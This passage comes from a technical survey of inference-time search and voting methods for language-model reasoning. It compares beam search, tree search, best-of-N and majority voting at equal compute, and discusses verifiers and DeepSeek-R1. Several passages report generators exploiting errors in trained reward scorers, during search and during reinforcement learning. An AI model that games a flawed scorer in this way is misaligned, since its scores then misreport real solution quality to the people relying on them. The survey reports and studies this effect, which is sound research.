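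| Bird, perfect verifier | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |

With the trained verifier, tree search scored lower than best-of-5 on both benchmarks, though not significantly. It took 266 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 16 for best-of-5. On GSM8K, with GPT-3.5 as the verifier, tree search scored 51.0% and best-of-5 scored 47.6%, but tree search was tested on only 100 problems and the difference was again not significant.

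Running the queries, a partial but exact check that takes little compute, helped much more than searching. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs in which the untrained CodeLlama-13B had preferred the wrong query, and in 25 of them that query didn't run. Giving such queries a score of zero removed many of the errors that would have misled a search, raising the share of correctly ranked pairs on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%.

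The 90% figure is specific to this search and these tasks, and that accuracy is no longer hard to reach. GPT-4-Turbo ranked 93.8% of the GSM8K pairs correctly in 2024, but it was too expensive for Chen and colleagues to use in the search. Current models would almost certainly do better, though they could still fall below 90% on longer problems with errors that are harder to spot.

The search rule can also be at fault. Wei and colleagues call it inverse inference scaling when extra rollouts lower accuracy, and they attribute it to imperfect rewards. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, saw such a decline in an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K and the Game of 24. They removed it without changing any model, mainly by using sequential halving, which gives each remaining candidate the same number of trials, drops the worse half and repeats. This prevents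 an early lucky score from attracting most of the budget. Accuracy then rose with the budget, reaching 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on the Game of 24. A decline in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is too weak for search.

### Searching with an estimate of uncertainty

If a verifier could flag its unreliable scores, the search could use them more cautiously. Two papers from 2026 tried this under the same name, uncertainty-aware tree search, and reached different conclusions.

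*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the verifier's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. The program scores the same prefix several times, each time with a different random part of the verifier's network switched off. If the scores vary a lot, the prefix is probably unlike the verifier's training data. On one MATH problem, Math-Shepherd's scorer gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

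The search then works as follows:

1. Score every prefix a few times and calculate the mean and the variance.
2. Find the prefixes with high variance whose mean, plus a small bonus, comes close to the best reliable score.
3. Score those prefixes again, with more passes for the most promising.
4. Share out the next continuations by mean score, as REBASE does.

Another version trains a small controller to adjust the budgets and thresholds during the search. Song and colleagues included the extra scoring in the total compute. On their hardware, generating one step took as long as 18 scoring passes. At equal compute budgets, they report higher accuracy than best-of-N, beam search and REBASE on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, using instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models.

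*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, an ICLR workshop paper, instead trains a second model to predict when the process reward model is wrong. The search generates more continuations where the second model predicts high uncertainty.

| | Song and colleagues | *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | spread of repeated scores | separately trained model |
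| Response to high uncertainty | more scoring of promising prefixes | more continuations |
| Instruction-tuned generators | better than beam search | equal to beam search |
| Reasoning models | not tested | worse as compute grows |

The two papers disagree only about instruction-tuned generators, and they tested different methods on those. The workshop paper's uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data, but not in the search. The paper attributes this to the search reaching unusual prefixes, on which the uncertainty model becomes unreliable for the same reason as the process reward model.

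Song and colleagues prove that the expected loss from bad selections can grow in proportion to the number of steps T when a search ignores uncertainty, but only on the order of √(T ln T) with their method. The proof assumes that the verifier's average score over many dropout passes equals the true quality, so the result doesn't cover a verifier that consistently overrates a mistake. More passes would only estimate the wrong value more precisely. The bonus in the proof is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it can't change their order, and the improvement comes entirely from averaging more passes.

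In the MATH example, extra scoring helps only if the wrong step's average turns out to be below 0.76. A search could instead lower the score of any prefix with high variance, but it would also discard good but unusual steps. Song and colleagues' main ablations vary the dropout rate and the number of first passes. They don't compare the method with extra scoring of randomly chosen prefixes, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which scores are uncertain.

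## Comparisons at equal compute

Whether beam search beats a simpler method often depends on how researchers measure compute. Experiments so far have matched methods by number of finished solutions, generated tokens, operations or running time, and the choice of measure can change which method does better.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Hariri and colleagues argue that an experiment evaluates a whole inference system, not just a model or a search method. The system includes the prompt, sampling settings, verifier, selection rule, stopping rule and budget. Even a small change to the selection rule can matter a lot. In one test, they applied several rules to the same 80 solutions per problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Choosing the solution with the highest total log-probability gave 77.5% accuracy, close to the 78.3% from a plain majority vote. Choosing the one with the highest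 average log-probability per token gave 65.8%, about ten points below the accuracy of a single sample.

Using the same solutions isolates the effect of the selection rule. It doesn't work for comparing search methods, which write different solutions, or for measuring how much an early-stopping rule saves. For those purposes, each method has to run from start to finish under a budget that covers everything:

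total compute = generation + scoring + control + final decision

Generation includes abandoned branches and warm-up samples, and control includes deciding when to stop. Few experiments meet this standard. Even Hariri and colleagues plot their own verifier results against the number of solutions, leaving out the verifier's computation. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark, includes the process reward model's operations but assigns no computation to confidence scores.

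Differences in accuracy can also arise by chance. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on MATH-500 and 9 points on one year's 30 AIME questions. Testing both methods on the same problems gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a lead of one AIME question is still weak evidence. Researchers often estimate the error by redrawing problems at random from the benchmark and recalculating the accuracy. Hariri and colleagues point out that this accounts only for the choice of problems. A new run would also produce different solutions, and measuring that variation requires repeating the whole search.

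### Search by difficulty and budget

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared search methods on 500 MATH problems with Google's PaLM 2-S*. They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N exploited its errors, probably because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset. They then trained another on continuations sampled from their own generator.

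The experiment matched three methods by the amount of text they generate:

- **Weighted voting** samples N complete solutions. (Snell and colleagues call it best-of-N weighted.)
- **Beam search** scores N prefixes per round and keeps the best N/M. With N = 64 and M = 4, it keeps 16 and writes four continuations of each.
- **Lookahead search** is a beam search that writes up to k further steps before it scores a candidate. The extra steps show where the candidate leads, but they raise the cost to N × (k + 1) solutions. With a budget of 64 and k = 3, N is only 16.

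Beam search was clearly ahead at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind weighted voting. Lookahead search generally did worst at equal budgets. Snell and colleagues attribute the weak results at large budgets to over-optimisation. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

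They also consider lookahead search representative of Monte Carlo tree search at inference time, because a trained scorer reduces the need for random exploration. This somewhat overstates the similarity, since lookahead search can't return to a branch it has dropped.

The averages combine opposite results on easier and harder problems. Snell and colleagues took 2,048 samples per problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the share of correct answers. On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, while weighted voting did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently outperformed weighted voting. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

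A likely explanation is that the generator already solves most easy problems, so a stronger search mainly finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare and the verifier's guidance helps find them. Yu, Li and Wang saw search do worst on hard problems, but they measured coverage and matched the methods by number of finished solutions, which favours sampling.

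### A different method for each difficulty

If the best method depends on the problem, a system can choose it accordingly. Snell and colleagues define the compute-optimal strategy for problem q and budget N as

θ*(q, N) = the settings θ that maximise the chance of a right answer to q

where θ includes the search method and its parameters. They approximate this by finding the best settings for each difficulty group. To avoid choosing and testing on the same problems, they chose the settings on half of each group, measured accuracy on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

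The paper's abstract reports that this improves efficiency more than fourfold over best-of-N. The detailed results for search are weaker, because the strategy with 16 solutions only nearly matched weighted voting with 64. The fourfold gain is clearer when the generator revises its earlier answers, where 64 solutions beat 256 independent ones.

Snell and colleagues had to train the generator to revise, using examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the versions. For easy problems, using the whole compute budget on one chain of revisions worked best. Harder problems needed a mix of separate attempts and revisions, presumably because revising doesn't help much when the whole approach is wrong.

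Neither saving includes the compute used to measure difficulty, which takes 2,048 samples, 128 times the 16 that the strategy then uses. The first way of measuring difficulty also needs an answer key, so Snell and colleagues tested a second that sorts problems by the verifier's average score on the same samples. For search, the second worked about as well at small budgets but lost some of the gain at larger ones.

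They acknowledge the omission and suggest that the samples used to measure difficulty could also serve as candidate solutions. But a few samples give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the generator solves a problem half the time, the share of right answers has a standard error of 1 percentage point with 2,048 samples and 12.5 points with 16.

Even a rough estimate of problem difficulty can be useful. Suppose an exact checker is available and two problems share a budget of 20 samples. The generator solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. With ten samples each, the average chance of success is 83%. With two samples for the easy problem and 18 for the hard one, it is 92%.

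*Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) estimates difficulty from quick answers that the model gives without written reasoning. The method weights each answer by its token probabilities and calculates the entropy

E = −Σ P(a) log P(a), summed over the different answers a

where P(a) is the share of the total weight behind answer a. The entropy is zero if all the quick answers agree and 1.39 if the weight is split equally among four. The program ranks the problems by entropy and sets their budgets before it generates any full solutions, so these can all run in parallel. The estimate has a weakness, however: a problem that the model cannot solve at all may also have high entropy and receive a large budget for nothing.

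Another option is to adjust the budget during the run. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning Programs with Certaindex* measures how stable the current answer is during voting or tree search, and stops the run when more compute is unlikely to change the answer. As with the stopping rules for majority voting, a stable answer may still be wrong.

### A small model with search or a larger model

Extra compute can also go into training a larger model. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* using their compute-optimal strategy with a model about 14 times as large that generated one solution at temperature zero. They counted the usual two operations per parameter for each generated token and six for each training token.

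Making a model M times as large therefore multiplies the compute for both training and generation by M. If the smaller model has the same total compute, it can increase its generation by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens that the larger model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number of training tokens. With M = 14, the factor is 258 for R = 0.16, 63 for R = 0.79 and 16 for R = 22. A model that answers few questions leaves a lot of saved training compute to spend on each, while a heavily used model leaves little.

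The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on harder ones if R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest problems and when R was high. This fits the search results, where no method helped much on problems that the generator almost never solved.

The comparison favours the smaller model in some ways. The formula omits the verifier's compute, the difficulty groups came from the answer key, and the larger model ran without voting or search. A user choosing between two existing models also saves no training compute, so the factor is only 14. That is close to the R = 22 case, in which the larger model often did better.

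### The generator and the scorer

Snell and colleagues used one generator and a scorer trained for it. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied both. They used Llama and Qwen generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and process reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion. They compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS, which runs several separate beam searches. The budgets for these comparisons were mostly 4 to 256 solutions.

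The best method often depended on the scorer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, search improved steadily as the compute budget grew under the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math scorers. Under the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers, search did worse than a plain vote and usually worse than best-of-N. Those two scorers were trained on other models' solutions. A scorer that misjudges unfamiliar text does more harm when it selects every step than when it only ranks finished solutions.

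The choice of scorer also affects how much text a search generates. At the same nominal budget, searches with one RLHFlow scorer generated almost twice as many tokens as searches with another. The first scorer was trained on longer solutions (an average of 333 tokens, compared with 237) and may have learned to prefer them. Methods matched by number of solutions can therefore still differ nearly twofold in compute.

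Liu and colleagues also changed the measure of difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so most of the five equal groups would contain only easy problems. They instead called a problem easy if the generator solves it at least half the time, medium at 10% to 50%, and hard below 10%. Generators under 7 billion parameters did best with best-of-N on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search did well on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N did best at every difficulty level.

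Stronger generators also gained less. The last column gives the accuracy with the best combination of method and settings on MATH-500:

| Generator | One solution | Plain vote | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
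| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator reached 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter scorer, compared with 87.2% for a plain vote by the 72-billion-parameter generator. Most of the computation in the first setup went into scoring. Generating a token with the small model and processing it with the scorer takes about 10% more operations than generating it with the large model. This is good evidence for search, at least on problems close to the scorer's training data.

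The comparison in the paper's title is less convincing. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct needed a budget of 512 to reach 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.4% for one solution from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a difference of four problems. It solved three questions on AIME 2024, while the larger model solved seven. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 405-billion-parameter one on both, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and solving nine AIME questions.

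Liu and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter model also used fewer operations at inference, 3.1 × 10^17 compared with 4.3 × 10^17 for the large model. Generating about 100,000 tokens for each of 500 problems would account for the small model's whole figure, leaving no operations for the scorer. If a scorer read every token once, the total would be more than twice the large model's with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, and 18 times the large model's with a 72-billion-parameter scorer. The small model still took far less compute to train.

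### When voting catches up with search

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LiteSearch*, tried to reduce the compute that tree search wastes on branches that need little exploration. Their search always extends the prefix with the highest estimated value v, but gives it a limited number of children:

b = log(1 − ε) ÷ (d × log(1 − v)), rounded up, to a maximum of 10

Here d is the depth and ε is the target chance of success, 0.9 by default. At depth 1, b is the number of independent attempts needed to succeed at least once with probability ε. A first step with a value of 0.9 gets one child, and one with a value of 0.5 gets four. At greater depths, the formula gives fewer children. The search stops when it finds a solution with a value above 0.8.

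The table shows results on GSM8K with Mixtral-8×7B as the generator. One version of LiteSearch adds child nodes one at a time, and the other adds them all at once.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 60.7% | 140 |
| Plain vote, 20 solutions | 76.9% | 2,630 |
| Weighted vote, 5 solutions | 77.9% | 660 |
| Weighted vote, 10 solutions | 83.0% | 1,320 |
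| Weighted vote, 20 solutions | 84.3% | 2,630 |
| Beam search | 80.1% | 2,220 |
| LiteSearch, one child at a time | 79.7% | 410 |
| LiteSearch, all children at once | 82.3% | 550 |
| LiteSearch, with voting on doubtful answers | 84.7% | 990 |

The search won at small budgets, and weighted voting caught up at about two to five times the tokens. Wang and colleagues examined the problems that only the 20-solution weighted vote solved, ranking each problem's 20 solutions by value. The highest-ranked correct solution placed 1.4 on average after the last step but 3.0 after the first. The search had to choose using the less accurate early scores.

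The last row shows a practical way to allocate compute by difficulty. The program searches first and samples 20 solutions for a weighted vote only if the search's answer has a value below 0.9. This method beat the 20-solution vote while using 62% fewer tokens, and it needs no separate estimate of difficulty.

With Llama3-8B as the generator, LiteSearch scored 75.7% using 590 tokens per problem, while a plain vote scored 66.7% using 2,380. These counts exclude the search's value network, which also has 8 billion parameters. If the value network read each generated token once, the search's total compute would equal about 1,180 generated tokens, still about half the vote's. But these are grade-school problems, and the network had trained on solutions to problems from the same dataset.

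In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, presented in 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy on mathematics problems against both generation budget and running time. They found that Monte Carlo tree search did best with ample compute, but they recommend best-of-N when compute is scarce because it is simple and fast.

Snell and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the simpler method catching up as the budget grew. The result also differs from that of Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, where Monte Carlo tree search used eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8 without an improvement. Scorer quality may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained their scorer on steps for which several language models agreed on the location of the error, and such a scorer may stay reliable under more search. "Monte Carlo tree search" also refers to quite different procedures.

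### Counting verifier calls

If checking takes more compute than generating, the number of checks may be a better measure than the number of tokens. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, tries to save checks by screening the possible next steps first:

1. The generator proposes steps in a fixed format.
2. A program rejects any that use an undefined symbol or contradict a known constraint.
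3. A small network ranks the rest.
4. The verifier checks only the top few, with a larger number where the ranking scores vary more.

The tests used Llama 3.2 1B on 500 MATH problems:

| Method | Verifier calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | none | 30.6% |
| Weighted voting, 64 solutions | 64 | 42.4% |
| Plain vote, 64 solutions | listed as 64 | 44.6% |
| Beam search | 64 | 51.8% |
| Checking every proposed step | 64 | 45.0% |
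| Adding step 2 | 58 | 47.6% |
| Adding a ranking by estimated distance from the goal | 54 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The full method was the most accurate and used 30% fewer calls than the alternatives, although the paper's abstract reports 44% fewer. Rejecting impossible steps improved accuracy and reduced the number of calls.

The counts of verifier calls are hard to compare across methods. A plain vote uses no verifier, so its true count is zero. One call may cover a single step or a whole solution, and a beam search that scored 64 prefixes at each of ten steps would need 640 calls, not 64. The counts also exclude the computation of the ranking network, which has to process every candidate. The rule in step 4 is questionable too, because widely spread scores can mean that one candidate is clearly best and needs less checking.

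A verifier uses compute that could otherwise generate more votes, so it has to improve accuracy more than those votes would. Here, weighting votes by the scorer's ratings did slightly worse than a plain vote. In the Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency experiments, 25 plain votes also beat five weighted ones on average and used less compute.

### Memory and waiting time

Two searches with the same number of operations can take quite different amounts of time. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. To generate each new token, the hardware has to move the model's parameters and this cache from memory to the processor, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

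Prefixes with the same opening steps can share part of the cache. Suppose a search has 64 prefixes of 1,000 tokens each. The cache holds 64,000 tokens if they share nothing, but only 800 + 64 × 200 = 13,600 if they all share the first 800 tokens. When the cache no longer fits in memory, the hardware has to process the prefixes in smaller groups, or discard parts of the cache and recompute them later.

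*ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared beam search, DVTS and REBASE using Llemma-34B on 100 MATH-500 problems. At a width of 256, the three methods used similar numbers of operations and model calls, but REBASE took considerably longer because it keeps more varied prefixes, which share less of the cache. That variety also makes it more accurate. Monte Carlo tree search has a different problem if it runs its trials one after another, because the hardware then has to load the parameters again for each trial instead of once for many parallel prefixes.

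Hooper and colleagues' method, also called ETS (efficient tree search), chooses the set of prefixes that maximises

(share of REBASE weight kept) − λ_b × (share of tree nodes kept) + λ_d × (share of clusters kept)

The REBASE weight is the number of continuations that REBASE would give a prefix. The second term favours prefixes that share earlier steps. For the third term, a small language model clusters prefixes whose latest steps mean the same thing, and the term preserves variety by rewarding the search for keeping at least one prefix from each cluster.

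Relative to REBASE at a width of 256, ETS reduced the average cache size 1.8-fold and solved 1.4 times as many problems per hour. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.8%, compared with 52.0% for REBASE. Hooper and colleagues chose the strongest memory penalty that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, so the similar accuracy is partly a result of that choice. The choice does not invalidate the speed-up, which a count of operations would not have shown.

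### Winners by budget and difficulty

The table lists the best method in each setting, using each experiment's own measure of compute. In the rows for Snell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, difficulty means how hard the problems are for the generator. In the other rows, it describes the benchmark.

| Source | Generator | Budget | Difficulty | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | small | all problems together | beam search |
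| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | large, up to 256 solutions | easiest two-fifths | weighted voting |
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | up to 256 solutions | third and fourth fifths | beam search |
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | up to 256 solutions | hardest fifth | none helped much |
| Liu and colleagues | under 7 billion parameters | 4 to 256 solutions | easy | best-of-N |
| Liu and colleagues | under 7 billion parameters | 4 to 256 solutions | medium and hard | beam search |
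| Liu and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 4 to 256 solutions | easy and medium | DVTS |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 4 to 256 solutions | hard | beam search |
| Liu and colleagues | 72 billion parameters | 4 to 256 solutions | all levels | best-of-N |
| Wang and colleagues | Mixtral-8×7B | about 550 tokens | grade-school problems | LiteSearch |
| Wang and colleagues | Mixtral-8×7B | about 1,000 tokens or more | grade-school problems | LiteSearch, then voting if in doubt |
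| Chen and colleagues | Qwen models | scarce | competition problems | best-of-N |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen models | ample | competition problems | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Qu | Llama 3.2 1B | up to 64 verifier calls | competition problems | selective checking of steps |

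## Search around models trained to reason at length

Most of the generators in the earlier comparisons write one short solution. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and it can try an approach, check it, abandon it and start another. That is a search inside a single chain, so an outside search is only worthwhile if it adds something the chain doesn't already do.

### Search within one chain

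*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an open model to reason this way. A first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each training question, and a program rewarded each one for a right answer in the required format. Training then made a solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the 16) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

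If four of the 16 solutions are right and only correctness is rewarded, each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question provides no training signal. DeepSeek did not reward checking or backtracking, but the chains grew longer during training and contained more of both. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added training stages, partly to make the reasoning more readable, and called the result R1.

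R1 also uses more compute on harder problems. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Snell and colleagues needed 2,048 samples per problem to measure difficulty before they could allocate compute by it.

Checking answers inside the chain can raise accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each approach to a problem gives the right answer 20% of the time, and the model rejects 75% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If it keeps trying until an answer passes, it is right 50% of the time and needs 2.5 approaches on average. Two or three separate short solutions would take about as much text, but each would be right only 20% of the time. Trying for longer doesn't raise the 50%, because the model can't detect the wrong answers that pass, just as weak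 unit tests let some wrong programs through.

Later attempts in a chain can use what earlier ones found, which separate branches of a tree can't do. However, the model has to write the attempts one after another. More text can also make the answer worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes budget forcing, in which a program inserts the word "Wait" to stop the model from ending its reasoning. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, average accuracy fell as chains got longer, and most of the extra length came from the model revising its own work.

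### DeepSeek's attempts with step scores and tree search

Early in R1's development, DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, and it lists both as unsuccessful. It gives three reasons for the failure of the process reward models:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale.
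- The generator learns to exploit a trained scorer during reinforcement learning, and retraining the scorer takes more compute.

These objections mainly apply to using step scores in training. DeepSeek considers process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and useful for guided search, but found their benefit too small to justify the compute they added to large-scale reinforcement learning.

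DeepSeek tested tree search by prompting the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then running a search guided by a trained value model. It trained both the generator and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process. Since text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, DeepSeek limited the number of branches at each node, which sometimes left the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train well. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can help at inference with a good value model, but it couldn't get the generator to keep improving over repeated rounds.

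rStar-Math did get four rounds of improvement from a similar loop in the same year, but only on mathematics and with steps that a program could run. DeepSeek's failure is therefore evidence about its own more general version, and the company itself cautions against concluding that these methods can't work.

The 7-billion-parameter rStar-Math generator scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 with search over 16 solutions. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions scored 55.5% with a single long chain of reasoning, although it had a much stronger teacher.

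### Voting over long chains

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, a process known as distillation. Voting helped these models much more than it helped GPT-4o:

| Model, AIME 2024 | One solution | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
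| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 86.7% |

Long chains therefore don't make voting redundant. Voting raised the score of R1 itself from 79.8% to 86.7%, or 26 of 30 questions. Its coverage with 64 samples was 90.0%, or 27 questions, so a perfect verifier could have added only one more.

DeepSeek also argues that voting can't replace long chains. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the 2024 competition problems, using an average of 711 tokens per solution, while R1 solved 61.8%. Voting over 16 GPT-4o solutions barely helped, although together they used about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 chain. But GPT-4o and R1 differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so a fairer comparison is DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model as R1. With one solution, V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about 40 points below R1 on the same test. DeepSeek gives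 no voting result for V3, so it is unclear how much of that gap voting would close.

Voting also takes much more compute when each vote is a long chain. At R1's average length, 64 chains come to about 563,000 tokens per problem, compared with 46,000 for GPT-4o's short solutions. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) calls the token use of sampling many long chains "prohibitive".

### Learning from verified solutions

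Reinforcement learning and verifier-guided search both rely on a signal that separates right solutions from wrong ones. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, argue that a model needs such a signal to make good use of a larger token budget. They compare verifier-free methods, which train a generator to copy correct solutions from an expert such as a larger model, with verifier-based methods. The latter use labels or scores for the generator's own solutions, either in reinforcement learning, as in R1's training, or in a search such as best-of-N.

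Their measure of success rewards speed as well as correctness. With a budget of H tokens, a solution earns one point for each token left once it reaches the right answer. If H is 10,000, a solution that gets there after 2,000 tokens earns about 8,000 points, and one that takes 8,000 tokens earns about 2,000. Suppose the expert's solutions are split evenly between these two lengths. A generator that copies them all equally averages 5,000 points, while one that learns from the rewards can favour the shorter solutions and approach 8,000.

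With n training examples, the theory gives these shortfalls from the best achievable score:

verifier-free: at least on the order of H / √n in the worst case

verifier-based: at most on the order of H / n

If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays roughly constant. This result requires that the base model's solutions to a problem vary widely in reward, and that the model have a reasonable chance of writing one slightly better than its own average. Without that chance, the rewards would have little to reinforce.

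The theorem alone doesn't show that the difference in accuracy widens, because the maximum score grows along with the gap. If the gap were exactly √H, it would be 100 points out of 10,000, or 1%, but 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. The experiments give more direct support for a widening difference. With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of verifier-based methods grew with the budget, and best-of-N with a verifier beat s1, a reasoning model trained by copying, over a range of budgets.

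In DeepSeek's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, while one of the same size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. These results seem to contradict the theory, but it assumes an expert whose solutions are fairly similar to the base model's own, and R1 is a far stronger model. R1 had also learned from verified answers, so its student benefited from verification indirectly.

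Setlur and colleagues' argument supports reinforcement learning on long chains as much as it supports best-of-N. They do not compare search inside the chain with search around it.

### Shortest chains, beam search and voting

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested four methods on eight open models, six of them reasoning models. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, both halves of AIME 2025, and GPQA Diamond. One method was majority voting, and the other three were:

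- **First finish search** starts N chains at once, stops when the first k have finished, and votes among those.
- **Last finish search** waits for all N and votes among the k longest.
- **Beam search** keeps the N most probable prefixes by the generator's own probabilities, without a trained scorer.

The table shows how many of the 60 AIME questions each method solved with eight chains or a beam of eight. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

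| Generator | Beam search | Majority voting | First to finish | Last to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 41 | 49 | 47 | 36 |
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 49 | 45 | 41 |
| DAPO-32B | not given | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 49 | 46 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 51 | 24 | 47 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35 | 42 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 18 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, not a reasoning model | 15 | 23 | 15 | 20 |

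Majority voting was best or tied for best with every model. A gap of two or three questions could be chance, but beam search lost by four to 21 questions in all seven comparisons. With R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. Beam search ranked text by its probability here, which also worked badly in the experiments of Dalal and colleagues. This may be because continuing a mistaken argument is often more probable than interrupting it, so the beam drops the prefixes in which the model corrects itself. The results don't show how beam search would perform with a good scorer.

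Agarwal and colleagues also compared short and long chains on easier and harder questions. R1's shorter chains were right more often on both, and on the harder half they were right 61% of the time, against 48% for its longer chains. Qwen3-32B did better with short chains on easier questions, but on the harder half its long chains were right 45% of the time and its short ones 22%. They call models like R1 short-horizon and models like Qwen3-32B long-horizon, and attribute the difference to the models' reinforcement learning algorithms, though that explanation is uncertain. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 counts as long-horizon, but only because its long chains did one point better on hard questions (34% against 33%).

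The recommended method depends on the type of model and the budget:

| Type of model | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon reasoning model | start many chains, return the first to finish | majority voting |
| Long-horizon reasoning model | one chain | majority voting |
| Non-reasoning model | start many chains, return the first to finish | majority voting |

Difficulty does not change the choice, unlike in the experiments of Snell and colleagues, who used a trained step scorer.

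The advice for small budgets depends on how the paper counts tokens. For QwQ-32B, it lists 10,400 tokens in total for first finish search and 106,000 for voting. But the first chain to finish took about 9,600 tokens, so if seven others were running alongside it, the eight together generated about 77,000, a saving of about a quarter instead of 90%. The paper also reports that starting more chains lowers the token count for short-horizon models, which is possible only if the count leaves out the abandoned chains. First finish search therefore works well for cutting waiting time, here by almost half, but it uses much more compute than a single chain.

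### Step scores on long chains

*Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that beam search guided by a process reward model, a trained step scorer, did not consistently beat methods without one on long chains. The paper attributes this to "step quality degradation", in which the expected quality of steps either rises to a single peak and then falls as the chain gets longer, or falls from the start. A search that keeps extending the best available prefix can therefore continue well past the point where extending it helps.

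The proposed remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, tries to stop the search at the peak. A z-score measures how unusual a value is:

z = (score − average of the comparison scores) ÷ (their standard deviation)

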